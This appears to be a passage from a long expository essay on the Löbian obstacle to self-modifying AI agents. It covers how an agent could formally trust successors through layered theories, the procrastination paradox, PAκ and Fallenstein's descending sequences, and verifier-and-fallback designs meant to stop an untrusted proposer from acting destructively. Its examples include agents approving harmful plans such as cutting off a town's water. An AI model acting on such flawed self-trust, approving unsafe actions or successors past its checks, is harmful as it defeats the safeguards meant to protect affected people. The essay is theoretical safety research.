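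Relaxing the rule also fails, because it gives the agent permission to do anything. Designers who trust T might let A0 act if the action is safe, or if T proves that the action is permitted. If P(b) means "b is permitted", the relaxed rule is P(b) ↔ (S(b) or □P(b)). T can prove □P(b) → P(b) straight from this rule, so by Löb's theorem it proves P(b), as it does Henkin's sentence. This holds for every action b, whether or not b is safe.

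### Weighing outcomes and limiting proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents either reach their goal or fail to. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same gap for an agent that compares expected utilities, meaning the average value of each action's outcomes, weighted by probability. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and takes another action only if it has proved that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

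Such an agent can approve a successor of the same design if it can prove that handing over control has the same expected utility as letting the successor act, that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's own, and that any action the successor proves to be at least as good as its fallback really is. The first two depend on the environment, and the agent can prove both in a favourable one. The third is the soundness schema again, which the agent cannot prove if the two agents share a consistent theory.

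By Löb's theorem, if the theory proved that the successor's proofs were reliable, it would also have to prove the absurd claim that every action is at least as good as the fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the new fallback would be "the worst of all possible policies". Their agent represents its uncertainty about the world with probabilities, but it still reasons about those probabilities with ordinary proofs, so this kind of uncertainty does not remove the obstacle.

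Real computers also have limited memory, whereas □φ allows a proof of any length. If A0 can use only proofs up to a fixed length, say a million symbols, then for a particular φ, T can prove that any such proof would be reliable, at worst by checking every possible proof up to that length. This avoids the obstacle for that limit and that φ, but A1 may not know how much memory its successors will have, so a result that covers any limit would be more useful.

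Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose a statement p(k) depends on a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough as k increases. If T proves, for all k at once, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Limiting an agent's computing power therefore does not make a general proof of self-trust possible.

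Critch mainly applied the result to a game between two programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof, of at most k symbols, that the other will cooperate, and refuses otherwise. If k is large enough, both programs find a proof and cooperate. This is surprising because each proof seems to depend on the other program cooperating first, and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked all got the answer wrong at first. The programs' code guarantees that they cooperate if cooperation is provable within the limit, and the bounded theorem turns this guarantee into a proof that they do cooperate.

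These programs make the conclusion true by acting on the proof, whereas A1 needs A0's proof to be right about something A0 does not control. If A0 proves that a bridge will hold, for example, the proof does not affect whether the bridge holds.

### A successor that reasons in a weaker theory

People who trust PA can add its soundness schema to it as new axioms, which gives a system called PA+1. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can take the missing step for a successor that reasons in PA, because it has an axiom stating that if PA proves an action safe, the action is safe. Adding PA+1's own soundness schema to PA+1 gives PA+2, which proves that PA+1 is sound, and so on.

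An agent that uses one theory in the sequence can trust only successors that use a lower one. An agent that starts with PA+3 can build a successor that uses PA+2, which can build one that uses PA+1, which can build one that uses PA. Three added layers of trust therefore allow three generations of successors, and the last cannot approve another agent that uses PA. PA proves the soundness of some weaker fragments of arithmetic, so the last agent could build successors that use those, but each would again be weaker than the one before.

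Fallenstein and Soares describe the same construction with ZFC at the bottom. An agent that starts seven layers up can rewrite itself only seven times, because each rewrite uses up a layer. They note that all these theories are consistent if we assume, beyond ZFC, that there is a very large infinite set called a strongly inaccessible cardinal. So there is no sign that the layers themselves are dangerous.

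An agent may also run out of layers quickly even if it never changes its code. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, keeping the same code is no different in principle from changing it, because either way the agent has to judge the program that will make its next decision. An agent that used one layer per decision and made a thousand decisions a second would use up a billion layers in less than twelve days.

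The designers could start with 10^100 layers. The theory would still have a short description, and no physical machine could use them all, so I think the countdown is a weaker objection than it first appears. But an agent still cannot approve an exact copy of itself, however many layers it has. Two robots with the same program could not approve each other, since each would need more layers than the other. Fallenstein and Soares did not find the solution particularly satisfactory, though they thought it might lead to better ones.

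### What each layer adds

Each successor down the sequence can also prove less than the agent that built it. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, which PA does not, and the same is true of each neighbouring pair. Goodstein sequences give a more concrete example of what an agent loses when it goes from PA+1 to PA.

To form a Goodstein sequence, write a number in powers of 2, including any exponents. Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. The sequence starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4, which is 2², continues with 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2×3² + 2×3 + 2. Replacing each 3 with a 4 gives 42, and subtracting 1 leaves 41. The next terms are 60, 83 and 109.

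The sequence eventually reaches 0, although it seems to grow forever. The number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever the starting number. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this.

For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0. It can even prove the general statement "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". But it cannot go from there to "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example of the same gap, using the statement "x does not code a proof of a contradiction". PA can prove this for each number x by checking x. But if PA could prove it for all x at once, it would prove its own consistency.

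PA+1 can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, because its extra axioms include "for every n, if PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0, then it does". An agent that uses PA+1 could therefore approve a device that runs a Goodstein sequence from any number a user enters and then switches itself off, whereas its PA successor could approve the device only for one number at a time. Engineers don't need such a device, which would take longer than the age of the universe to finish the sequence from 4. The successor loses some ability to prove things, but the known examples are very different from the proofs about chips and autopilots that made formal verification attractive.

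### Infinitely many layers

Starting with infinitely many layers does not stop them from running out. Let PA+ω (omega) be the theory that contains all of PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on. An agent that uses PA+ω can approve a successor with any finite number of layers, but not one that also uses PA+ω. It therefore has to choose a finite number for its successor, however large, and each later successor must have fewer layers than the one before.

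Adding layers on top of PA+ω only postpones the choice. An agent at PA+ω+2 can build one at PA+ω+1, which can build one at PA+ω, which then has to pick a finite number for its successor's level. The labels on these theories are ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers with ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the first agent's line of successors must end, however high it starts.

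Goodstein's proof relies on the same fact. If we replace the base in each line of the sequence with ω, 26 becomes ω²×2 + ω×2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²×2 + ω×2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't affect these expressions, and subtracting 1 always makes them smaller. The ordinals therefore keep decreasing even as the numbers grow, so the sequence has to end.

### Three principles in conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff traced the obstacle to three principles they wanted a self-modifying agent to satisfy together: the Vingean, naturalistic and tiling principles. Under the tiling principle, an agent should be able to approve successors built to its own design without a loss of reasoning power at each step.

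A1's failed argument depends on each of the principles. The Vingean principle means that A1 cannot work out which action A0 will take, and knows only that A0 will have proved that action safe. The tiling principle puts that proof in A1's own theory, where Löb's theorem applies. The naturalistic principle requires A1 to prove that building A0 leads to G or the default, as it would for any other action.

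Without the Vingean principle, A1 could predict that A0 will write 2 and 6 and check the sum. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a more general example of how easy tiling then becomes. The agent in the example chooses its responses to every possible situation in one enormous calculation. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it decides, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because, with only one calculation, no decision-maker ever has to trust another, and because no powerful agent could feasibly be built that way.

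Giving up the tiling principle leads to the countdown through weaker theories. Giving up the naturalistic principle would let designers use separate rules for inner and outer actions, so that A1 could install an approved kind of successor without first proving that everything the successor does is safe. The designers would then have to decide which actions count as inner. If A1 copies its program onto a rented computer, or pays a contractor to write a similar program, this may have the same effect on the world as rewriting its own memory.

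## What goes wrong if the agent simply assumes that its successors reason correctly?

Soares and Fallenstein would like an agent to be able to conclude, about a smarter successor with similar methods, that "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well". An agent cannot derive this from PA or ZFC, but designers who trust the theory could add it as an axiom. The agent could then approve exact copies of itself and faster versions without any countdown, but it could also put off its only task forever.

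### A button that can always wait

Suppose an agent wants to press a certain button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. Yudkowsky wrote about this problem in a 2013 technical note, and Fallenstein and Soares give the agent's reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent waits. At the next step, its successor (the same program) will either press the button or wait.
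2. If the successor presses the button, the agent has achieved its goal.
3. If the successor waits, it must have found an argument that someone will still press the button later.
4. The successor reasons correctly, so someone will.
5. Either way, someone will press the button, so the agent may wait.

At the next step nothing has changed, so the successor follows the same argument and waits too. Every later successor does the same, and no agent ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do some work "later".

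It is hard to find a step at which an agent makes a mistake. If the agent at step 100 pressed the button, the 99 agents before it would have been right to wait. Each agent's trust is justified if the next agent's is, and this chain of conditions never ends.

### The argument as a formal proof

Fallenstein and Soares's agents have two main parts. A suggester, which may be very intelligent but nobody fully trusts, proposes an action together with a proof. A verifier checks whether the proof shows that the action's expected utility (EU, on a scale from 0 to 1) is at least as high as that of a fallback action. If the suggester offers no valid proof, the agent takes the fallback action. Amin's interpreter similarly separates the proposer of a change from the gate that admits it, as does Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself.

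If the theory proves only true statements, this agent never does worse than its fallback, however bad the suggester is. Fallenstein and Soares relate the two parts to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's goal of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the agent probably beneficial, and the verifier, with a harmless fallback, is meant to make it almost certainly not destructive.

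In the button problem, pressing is the fallback, and EU(press) = 1. Waiting leads only to the next decision, so EU(wait) = EU(next), where "next" is whatever the agent does at the next step. The agent can wait only if the suggester proves that EU(wait) ≥ 1. Suppose that the agent's theory, T, includes its own soundness schema. T then proves each of these lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
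| 1 | Next is "press", or T proves EU(next) ≥ 1 | the agent's code |
| 2 | If next is "press", then EU(next) = 1 | the value of pressing |
| 3 | If T proves EU(next) ≥ 1, then EU(next) ≥ 1 | the soundness schema |
| 4 | EU(next) ≥ 1 | lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | EU(wait) ≥ 1 | waiting leads to the next decision |

The suggester can submit this proof, and the verifier will find that every line follows from T's axioms. The agent therefore waits, and the same proof is still valid at the next step.

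Line 5 is false. The suggester is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer in the same situation. An agent that waits once will therefore wait forever, which is worth nothing. If T were sound, it could not prove line 5, and the agent would press the button at the first step.

### An axiom that covers its own use

PA+1 includes the soundness schema for PA, but not for PA+1. T's schema must also cover proofs that use the schema itself. We can write down such a theory using the same kind of self-reference that let Löb's sentence L refer to its own code number. But the schema's instance for 0=1 amounts to a proof of T's consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T is inconsistent.

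An agent that uses T could therefore do much worse than procrastinate. Its verifier would accept a proof that demolishing a railway bridge is at least as good as doing nothing. A well-meaning suggester might never look for such a proof, but the verifier was meant to protect against suggesters that are not well-meaning.

Gödel's theorem already rules T out, but the reasoning about the button can also defeat designs to which the theorem does not directly apply. For example, designers could give each agent a different theory, which includes the soundness schema for the next agent's theory but not for its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless sequence of such theories. Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound. Each agent trusts the next agent's theory, which is all that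 line 3 requires. Fallenstein later found a similar failure in a system that replaces proofs with probabilities.

### How ordinary set theory gets the button pressed

An agent that reasons in ZFC doesn't have line 3, so it can't complete this proof. Without a proof that waiting is good enough, it takes its fallback action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

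Giving each successor a weaker theory also gets the button pressed. An agent that starts with PA+3 can leave the button to its successor, but after three handovers the agent uses PA, can't trust a successor to press the button, and presses it itself. If the sequence of weaker theories never ended, the agents could keep waiting.

If the fallback were to wait, the agent would press the button only when the suggester proposed it. The proof would be easy, because no action is worth more than 1, but the suggester doesn't have to offer it. Fallenstein and Soares recommend "do nothing" as a starting fallback because it is unlikely to destroy the world, but an agent with this fallback can meet its guarantee by never doing anything.

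An agent that refuses every successor would be safe from this kind of procrastination, but it would also turn down obvious improvements, such as a rewrite that only speeds up its search for proofs. We would like an agent to accept that rewrite and also to press the button in the button problem. The agent that uses ZFC presses the button but cannot justify the rewrite by relying on its successor's proofs. The agent that uses T can justify the rewrite but may never press the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

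### Does the paradox depend on proofs?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the informal reasoning does not depend on how the AI works, and needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning. The online post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* supports the first part of this claim with a version in which the agents do not use proofs. They consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that gives the probability that a program will produce a certain output, even if that program also consults the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. Otherwise, the agent may press or wait.

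Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that agent 5 or a later agent will press. The probability that agent 6 or a later agent will press would then also be below 1, so agent 5 would have to press. But that would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. The oracle must therefore give probability 1 that somebody will press, whichever agent we start from. No agent is then required to press. The oracle can consistently predict both that someone will press the button and that each agent will wait.

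Trust alone is not enough to produce the paradox. One reader of the post compared the paradox to a recursive definition with no base case, since each step refers to the next and the button is never pressed. The same gap appears in the equation EU(wait) = EU(next). If every agent waits, and V is the value of waiting, the equation becomes V = V. The correct value is 0, but 1 also satisfies the equation.

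The same reader argued that the problem disappears in a finite universe, or if the first agent builds in a quantity that must eventually run out. Another thought it unreasonable to require correct answers to infinite decision problems, because so many methods of reasoning fail on them. This is a fair reason to doubt that a real machine would wait forever. If researchers needed only a thousand successors, they could start with a thousand layers. But those who want an agent design to tile want trust to extend through an endless line of successors, so they cannot dismiss the problem because the line is endless.

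### Deadlines, discounts and other changes

Suppose the agent knows that the button will stop working after step 100. At step 100 waiting is worth nothing, so the agent presses the button. The agent at step 99 can correctly predict this and wait, and so can every agent before it. The deadline supplies the missing base case, so the task gets done even though all the earlier agents put it off.

Discounting, or giving less weight to later results, has a stronger effect. If each step of delay reduces the value of pressing by 10%, waiting is worth at most 0.9 and pressing now is worth 1, so the agent presses now. The equation for agents that always wait becomes V = 0.9V, whose only solution is 0. Even a discount of one in a million per step is enough, since V = 0.999999V has the same solution.

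A risk of breaking down has the same effect. Fallenstein and Soares's model already includes some probability that the agent will stop working as described before its next decision. If this probability is 1%, and a breakdown means that nobody ever presses the button, waiting is worth at most 0.99. Real machines nearly always face some such risk, so the exact form of the paradox, in which delay carries no penalty, would be rare in practice.

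But people may not want their AI to discount the future. In the discussion of the oracle version, one participant suggested making very late actions matter very little, then questioned whether this was the right goal. Such discounting implies that if a wonderful human civilisation lasted long enough and then died out, the result would be almost as good as if it had lasted indefinitely. Someone who disagrees would have to change what they value to avoid the paradox.

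Deadlines, discounts and breakdowns block the informal argument, but they don't help an agent whose theory T includes its own soundness schema. T is inconsistent whatever the task, so it proves every statement, including that waiting past the deadline is fine.

The paradox can arise even if the agent's situation changes at every step. If the agent had a clock, the five-step argument would work whatever time the clock showed. A change could still lead the agent to press the button by accident. If the suggester ran out of memory at step 50 and failed to submit a proof, for example, the agent would press it.

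The problem can even be easier when the agent and its successor face identical situations. If the agent realises that its successor will do exactly what it does, its only options are to press now or never press. A person sees this immediately, and one participant in the same discussion thought a good account of reasoning should capture it. But an agent can't reason this way about a smarter successor, whose choices may differ from its own in ways it can't predict.

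Whether an endless chain of trust leads to procrastination also depends on the type of goal. If the goal is "press the button at some time", no agent can be seen to have failed at any particular step, because there is always another step to come. But if the goal is "keep the bridge standing", any failure happens at a particular step. An agent cannot leave its own step's work to a successor, so it cannot procrastinate. If each agent keeps the bridge standing during its own step and hands over to another that will do the same, the bridge stands forever, even though no agent has worked out what all the later ones will do. Fallenstein used a similar restriction on goals to construct an endless sequence of sound theories, in which agents can trust their successors with a goal like "do not destroy the world".

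## Can different axioms let trust pass down without end?

A theory that includes its own soundness schema is inconsistent, and an agent that counts down through layers of trust eventually runs out of them. Passing trust around a circle also fails, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. If one theory proved a second consistent, the second proved a third consistent, and the third proved the first consistent, then the first could combine these proofs to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

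That leaves an endless sequence of different theories, each of which lets an agent trust a successor that uses the next. Logicians and MIRI's researchers have built such sequences. Fallenstein also found a way to keep the same theory throughout by adding an unknown number to it.

### Theories with no bottom layer

In the countdown, PA was the bottom layer, and each layer above it included the soundness schema for the one below. Suppose that there is no bottom layer. T(0) trusts T(1), T(1) trusts T(2), and so on forever, where each theory consists of PA and the soundness schema for the next:

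T(n) = PA + "if T(n+1) proves φ, then φ", for every φ

An agent that used T(0) could build a successor that used T(1), and no agent in the line would ever be left with only PA.

One short program can print the axioms of T(n) for any n, even though the definition looks circular. The axioms of T(0) refer to T(1), whose axioms refer to T(2), and so on without end, but each axiom only has to mention the next theory by number, so the program doesn't have to work out what T(n+1) proves. Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition. Stiennon wrote up the proof in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

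Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Let B be the statement "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent", and add B to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory can prove each of these lines:

1. Some theory T(k) is consistent, by B.
2. T(k) trusts T(k+1), so T(k) proves that T(k+1) is consistent.
3. T(k) therefore proves B.
4. T(k) includes PA and proves B, so PA and B together are consistent.

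The enlarged theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore disproves B, which means no theory in the sequence is consistent.

The sequence fails because PA can prove from the definition that line 2 holds for every k at once. Łełyk and Walsh state the general result that if a computer can list an endless sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the next consistent, then PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence does so.

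### Trust with a condition attached

Herreshoff repaired the sequence by attaching a condition to each theory's trust. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. The new theories are:

H(n) = PA + "if ψ(n), then if H(n+1) proves φ, then φ", for every φ

For any particular n, PA can decide ψ(n) by decoding n and checking the result. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, ψ(n) is true for every n, so H(n) can prove ψ(n) and then trust H(n+1). But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) is true for all n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The argument against the first sequence therefore fails at line 2 for this one.

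To see that the new theories are consistent, first suppose that ZF is inconsistent and that 1,000 is the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The condition in H(1000) is then false, so its extra axioms add nothing and H(1000) is equivalent to PA. H(999) trusts H(1000), which makes it PA+1. H(998) is PA+2, and so on down to H(0), which is PA+1000. ZF proves that all of these are consistent, and the same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then H(0) is consistent.

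The contrapositive is that if H(0) is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. If H(0) were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, so ZF would be inconsistent too. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, so is H(0). The later theories are also consistent, because H(0) could not consistently trust a line of theories that contained a contradiction.

In 1988, the logician Albert Visser had already built an endless sequence with this much trust. The condition in Łełyk and Walsh's version of his proof is that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, which is almost the same as Herreshoff's condition.

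The drawback is that every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. This follows from Löb's theorem. Let X be the statement "every H(n) proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves X. H(n) includes PA, so it also proves X, and therefore proves that H(n+1) proves ZF inconsistent. H(n) can then prove that ZF is inconsistent by cases. If ψ(n) is false, the number n codes a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is inconsistent. If ψ(n) is true, the axioms of H(n) imply that ZF is inconsistent, because H(n+1) proves it. This holds for every n, so X is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

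An agent that used H(0) would test one number after another and find no contradiction, yet still believe that some later number would reveal one. It would also believe that the chain of trust ended at that number, with a successor that used plain PA and could trust no further successors. The procrastination paradox arises because the agent leaves the button for that last successor to press, but the chain never reaches it.

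The false belief could do damage even if the agent never builds a successor. Suppose the agent considers a plan to shut down a town's water pump and restart it as soon as a search finds a contradiction in ZF. The agent can prove that the water will come back on, so it may approve the plan, leaving the town without water for as long as the search runs.

### An unknown number of steps

Fallenstein proposed giving every generation the same theory, one that is vague about how far its trust extends. She introduced the idea in a 2012 online post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. The title refers to Yudkowsky's question of how an AI could replace itself with a better one that believed just as much mathematics. The post describes a game in which a player starts with one point and an opponent shows the player a program. The player can keep the points and stop, double them, or self-destruct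 and lose everything. After a doubling, the opponent shows a new program, but the program from the previous round now makes the decision.

A careful player doubles only if the offered program will never self-destruct or hand over to one that does. The countdown would limit how often such a player could double. Fallenstein wanted a player that could approve copies of itself for as many rounds as the opponent liked.

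The proof in the first post had a mistake, which she corrected in *How to cheat Löb's theorem my second try*. The corrected theory, which we can call PAκ, extends PA with a new symbol, κ (kappa), for a whole number that the theory never specifies. For each statement C, it has the axiom:

If κ > 0 and PAκ proves C, then C′

Here C′ is C with κ−1 in place of κ. For example, if PAκ proves "this program is safe for κ steps" and κ is greater than 0, then the program is safe for κ−1 steps.

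Fallenstein showed by induction that everything PAκ proves is true whatever whole number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true because their condition, κ > 0, is false. If the axioms are true when κ is n, then any statement C that PAκ proves is also true when κ is n. When κ is n+1, C′ means that C is true for n, because κ−1 is n. So the axioms are also true when κ is n+1.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply because PAκ cannot prove that κ > 0, since anything it proves must also hold when κ is 0. For the statement 0=1, which doesn't mention κ, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0 and PAκ proves 0=1, then 0=1". PAκ therefore proves its own consistency only on the condition that κ > 0. Adding the axiom κ = 12 gives a stronger theory that proves PAκ consistent, but this is a new theory proving the consistency of an old one, as PA+1 does for PA.

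The player in the game doubles when it finds a PAκ proof that the program on offer is safe for κ steps, meaning that no program self-destructs in the next κ rounds. Otherwise it keeps its points. It can approve a copy of itself as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the copy's own decision is safe, because its code never tells it to self-destruct.
3. If the copy doubles, it has a PAκ proof that the next program is safe for κ steps.
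4. By the axiom, the next program is safe for κ−1 steps.
5. Together with the copy's own step, this makes κ steps.

The argument does not depend on which program the copy approves, so it satisfies the Vingean principle. It also works for a copy that searches through far more theorems before deciding.

In a chain of three handovers, A1 hands over to A2, A2 to A3, and A3 to A4. If κ stands for 3, A1 has proved that A2 is safe for 3 steps, which covers the decisions of A2, A3 and A4. A2 uses one step, so A3 needs to be safe for 2. A2 had a proof that A3 was safe for κ steps, and the axiom lets A1 conclude that A3 is safe for κ−1, which is 2. A3 uses another step, so A4 needs to be safe for only 1. A1 has no guarantee about A5, but A2's proof about A3 covers A5's decision if κ still stands for 3. Each agent guarantees one decision further than the agent before it, using the same axioms.

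The number 3 was arbitrary, and an outsider who accepts Fallenstein's induction can replace it with a billion. Fallenstein called the method parametric polymorphism, after the programming language feature that lets one piece of code work on many types of data. An agent that uses PAκ similarly reasons for every level of the countdown at once.

### What would an agent have to believe about κ?

The method works well as mathematics, but it's hard to say what κ stands for in the agent's picture of the world. Soares discussed this in comments on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a 2014 post by the pseudonymous writer Squark. Soares said that these agents think they might be inconsistent after step κ, but don't mind because their goals don't extend past it.

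An agent that uses PAκ behaves as if it cared about every future step, although its axioms describe an agent that stops caring at some point. For example, it would reject a successor that would demolish a bridge at step 1,001, because PAκ cannot prove that κ is at most 1,000. If κ were a particular number, such as 1,000, the agent would be willing to build that successor. The agent that uses PAκ also cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so it has no proof that even the next step matters.

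The beliefs also conflict over time. A person who expects a bridge to close in κ days should tomorrow expect it to close in κ−1 days. But an agent that uses PAκ builds a successor that starts again at κ. The predecessor regards the successor's belief that an action is safe for κ steps as one step too optimistic, even though it designed the successor to hold that belief.

PAκ is also weak. According to Fallenstein, if PAκ proves a statement that doesn't mention κ, then PA proves it too. An agent that used PAκ would gain a great deal of trust in its successors' safety but nothing else.

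Squark disliked that these agents always think their line of successors will end, and tried letting κ range over ordinals instead of whole numbers. An agent might then prove that κ is at least ω, so that its line never had to end. But the axiom requires a value just before κ, and ω has none, since there is no largest whole number. Squark later added a notice to the post saying that this step made the construction fail.

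### Claims that a single counterexample could refute

At the December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found theories that are sound and need no mysterious number. Fallenstein defined them by changing what Herreshoff's condition unlocks:

F(n) = PA + "if ψ(n), then F(n+1) is consistent"

In this version, ψ(n) refers to ZFC instead of ZF. Each theory adds one axiom to PA, which states only that the next theory is consistent. The argument that showed Herreshoff's theories to be consistent works for these too, with small changes. Everything that each F(n) proves is also true, because F(n+1) is consistent and so the extra axiom in F(n) is true.

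An agent generally needs to know more about its successor's theory than that it is consistent, but consistency is enough for statements of the form "this check succeeds at every time t". Suppose F(n+1) proves such a statement, but the check actually fails at time 500. Anyone can carry out the check for time 500, so F(n+1) can also prove that it fails there, which makes F(n+1) inconsistent. So if F(n+1) is consistent and proves that a check succeeds at every time, it does. The argument can be formalized in PA, so F(n) trusts F(n+1) about all statements of this form.

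"The AI never destroys anything" has this form if we write it as "for every t, the AI has destroyed nothing up to time t". If the world follows rules that a computer could in principle work through, a long enough calculation would settle whether the AI had destroyed anything by time t, because only a limited amount can happen by then. The calculation only has to be possible in principle, since a false claim of safety would then have a counterexample that could be proved. But someone has to define "destroyed" exactly enough for a program to recognise it.

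The statement "ZFC is inconsistent" does not have this form, because it says that a contradiction exists, and no single number could refute that. The false conclusion in Herreshoff's sequence therefore doesn't come back. It depended on H(n) trusting H(n+1) about an existence claim, and F(n) doesn't trust F(n+1) about such claims.

Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that compare discounted utilities. The value of an action is then an infinite sum, so a claim that one action is at least as good as another doesn't obviously have the right form. But the agent can cut the sums off. If the first step counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4 and so on, everything after the tenth step is worth at most 1/1,024. The agent can add 1/1,024 to the sum of an action's first ten terms and check that the total is at least as large as any finite part of the fallback's sum. The action is at least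 as good as the fallback exactly when this check succeeds for every cut-off. An agent that uses F(0) can therefore approve a successor that uses F(1) and compares actions in this way.

Each successor is still slightly weaker than its predecessor, because F(n) proves that F(n+1) is consistent and F(n+1) cannot prove its own consistency. But Fallenstein points out that the loss is small by one standard measure of a theory's strength, its proof-theoretic ordinal. Ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so from some generation onwards all the successors have the same ordinal. She conjectured that F(0) already has it too.

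### How much trust can an endless chain carry?

Logicians had already studied sequences like this. Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer could list an endless sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it could, even if all the theories are sound and include PA.

All the known examples use self-reference or some other trick. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, note that the theories mathematicians study for their own sake never seem to form an endless descending chain. This need not worry a designer, since being artificial doesn't make a sound theory unsound. But the only reason to adopt these axioms is that they make the chain work. There is no independent reason for an agent's trust in its successor to depend on whether some number codes a contradiction in ZFC.

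Later results show how far trust can extend beyond claims of the form "for all times, the check succeeds". In the table, each theory must be right about the kind of statement in question and must prove that the next theory is too.

| Kind of statement | Example | Does an endless chain exist? |
|---|---|---|
| At every time, a check succeeds | The bridge is always standing | Yes |
| For every case, some check succeeds | Every fault in the bridge gets repaired eventually | Yes |
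| From some time on, every check succeeds | After some date, the bridge never closes again | No, if a computer has to list the theories |
| Claims about all sets of numbers | Nobody can count down forever in a certain ordering | No |

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) sets out the results behind the second and third rows. An agent has to be able to work out which theory its successor will use, so a chain that no computer could list would be of little use to it. Pakhomov and Walsh proved the result in the fourth row, which holds for theories that can describe sets of numbers as well as numbers. It rules out even chains that no computer could list.

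A chain of the kind in the second row can support trust in the claim that someone will eventually press a button, but an agent with a fixed schedule for finding its proofs could not use that trust forever. Suppose that at step n every agent could find its proof of trust within, say, 2ⁿ seconds. All the agents would then procrastinate, and the first theory would have proved a false claim that someone would press the button. The theories in this chain prove no false claims of this kind, so the proofs of trust must sooner or later take longer than that to find. The agent that runs out of time then presses the button as its fallback action.

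The limit in the third row is more serious for an agent with long-term goals. "After some date, the AI causes no more accidents" is a natural goal, but no agent could pass full trust in claims of this form down an endless line of sound theories. Its designers would have to use a stricter goal instead, such as one that names the date.

### Four things to ask of a solution

In addition to an endless line of successors, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent to have coherent general beliefs, to trust its own code, and to trust a copy of its own prover elsewhere in the world as much as it trusts itself.

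All three working constructions allow trust to continue without end, but none lets the agent fully prove this. An agent that uses Herreshoff's theories believes the chain of trust will break. One that uses PAκ vouches for only κ steps. One that uses F(0) can trust its successor, which can trust the next, but PA cannot prove that every link holds. Fallenstein showed that if PA could prove this, F(0) would be inconsistent.

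The constructions differ most in what they prove about all numbers. An agent's belief about all numbers should agree with its beliefs about each number. Herreshoff's theories prove ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every later case, but also prove that some case is false. PAκ proves nothing false, but only if we can read κ as any number we like. An agent could not read κ that way, because κ limits its own concerns. Fallenstein's sound theories avoid these problems, since all their theorems are true. Fallenstein and Soares called this the more promising result, partly for that reason and partly because it allows an indefinite series of rewrites.

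It is harder for an agent to trust its own code. An agent that uses F(0) can approve a successor that uses F(1), but it cannot approve an exact copy of itself by the same argument. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, gave a general reason to expect difficulty here. He proved that if a theory includes statements of its own truth and also identifies the exact program that generates it, then, given some mild further axioms, the theory is untrue. A truthful machine of this kind therefore cannot know both that it is truthful and which machine it is. Alexander also constructed true theories that narrowly avoid this combination, so an agent that knows a little less about itself may be possible.

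Dan Willard, a computer scientist, sought self-trust by weakening arithmetic until Gödel's theorem no longer applied. Some of his consistent theories prove their own consistency. They can do so because they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product, which the usual proofs of Gödel's theorem need to build the code numbers of long proofs. These theories can still include many of the truths that PA proves about numbers. But an agent that cannot prove that multiplication always has an answer would have trouble reasoning about ordinary computer programs, including its successors.

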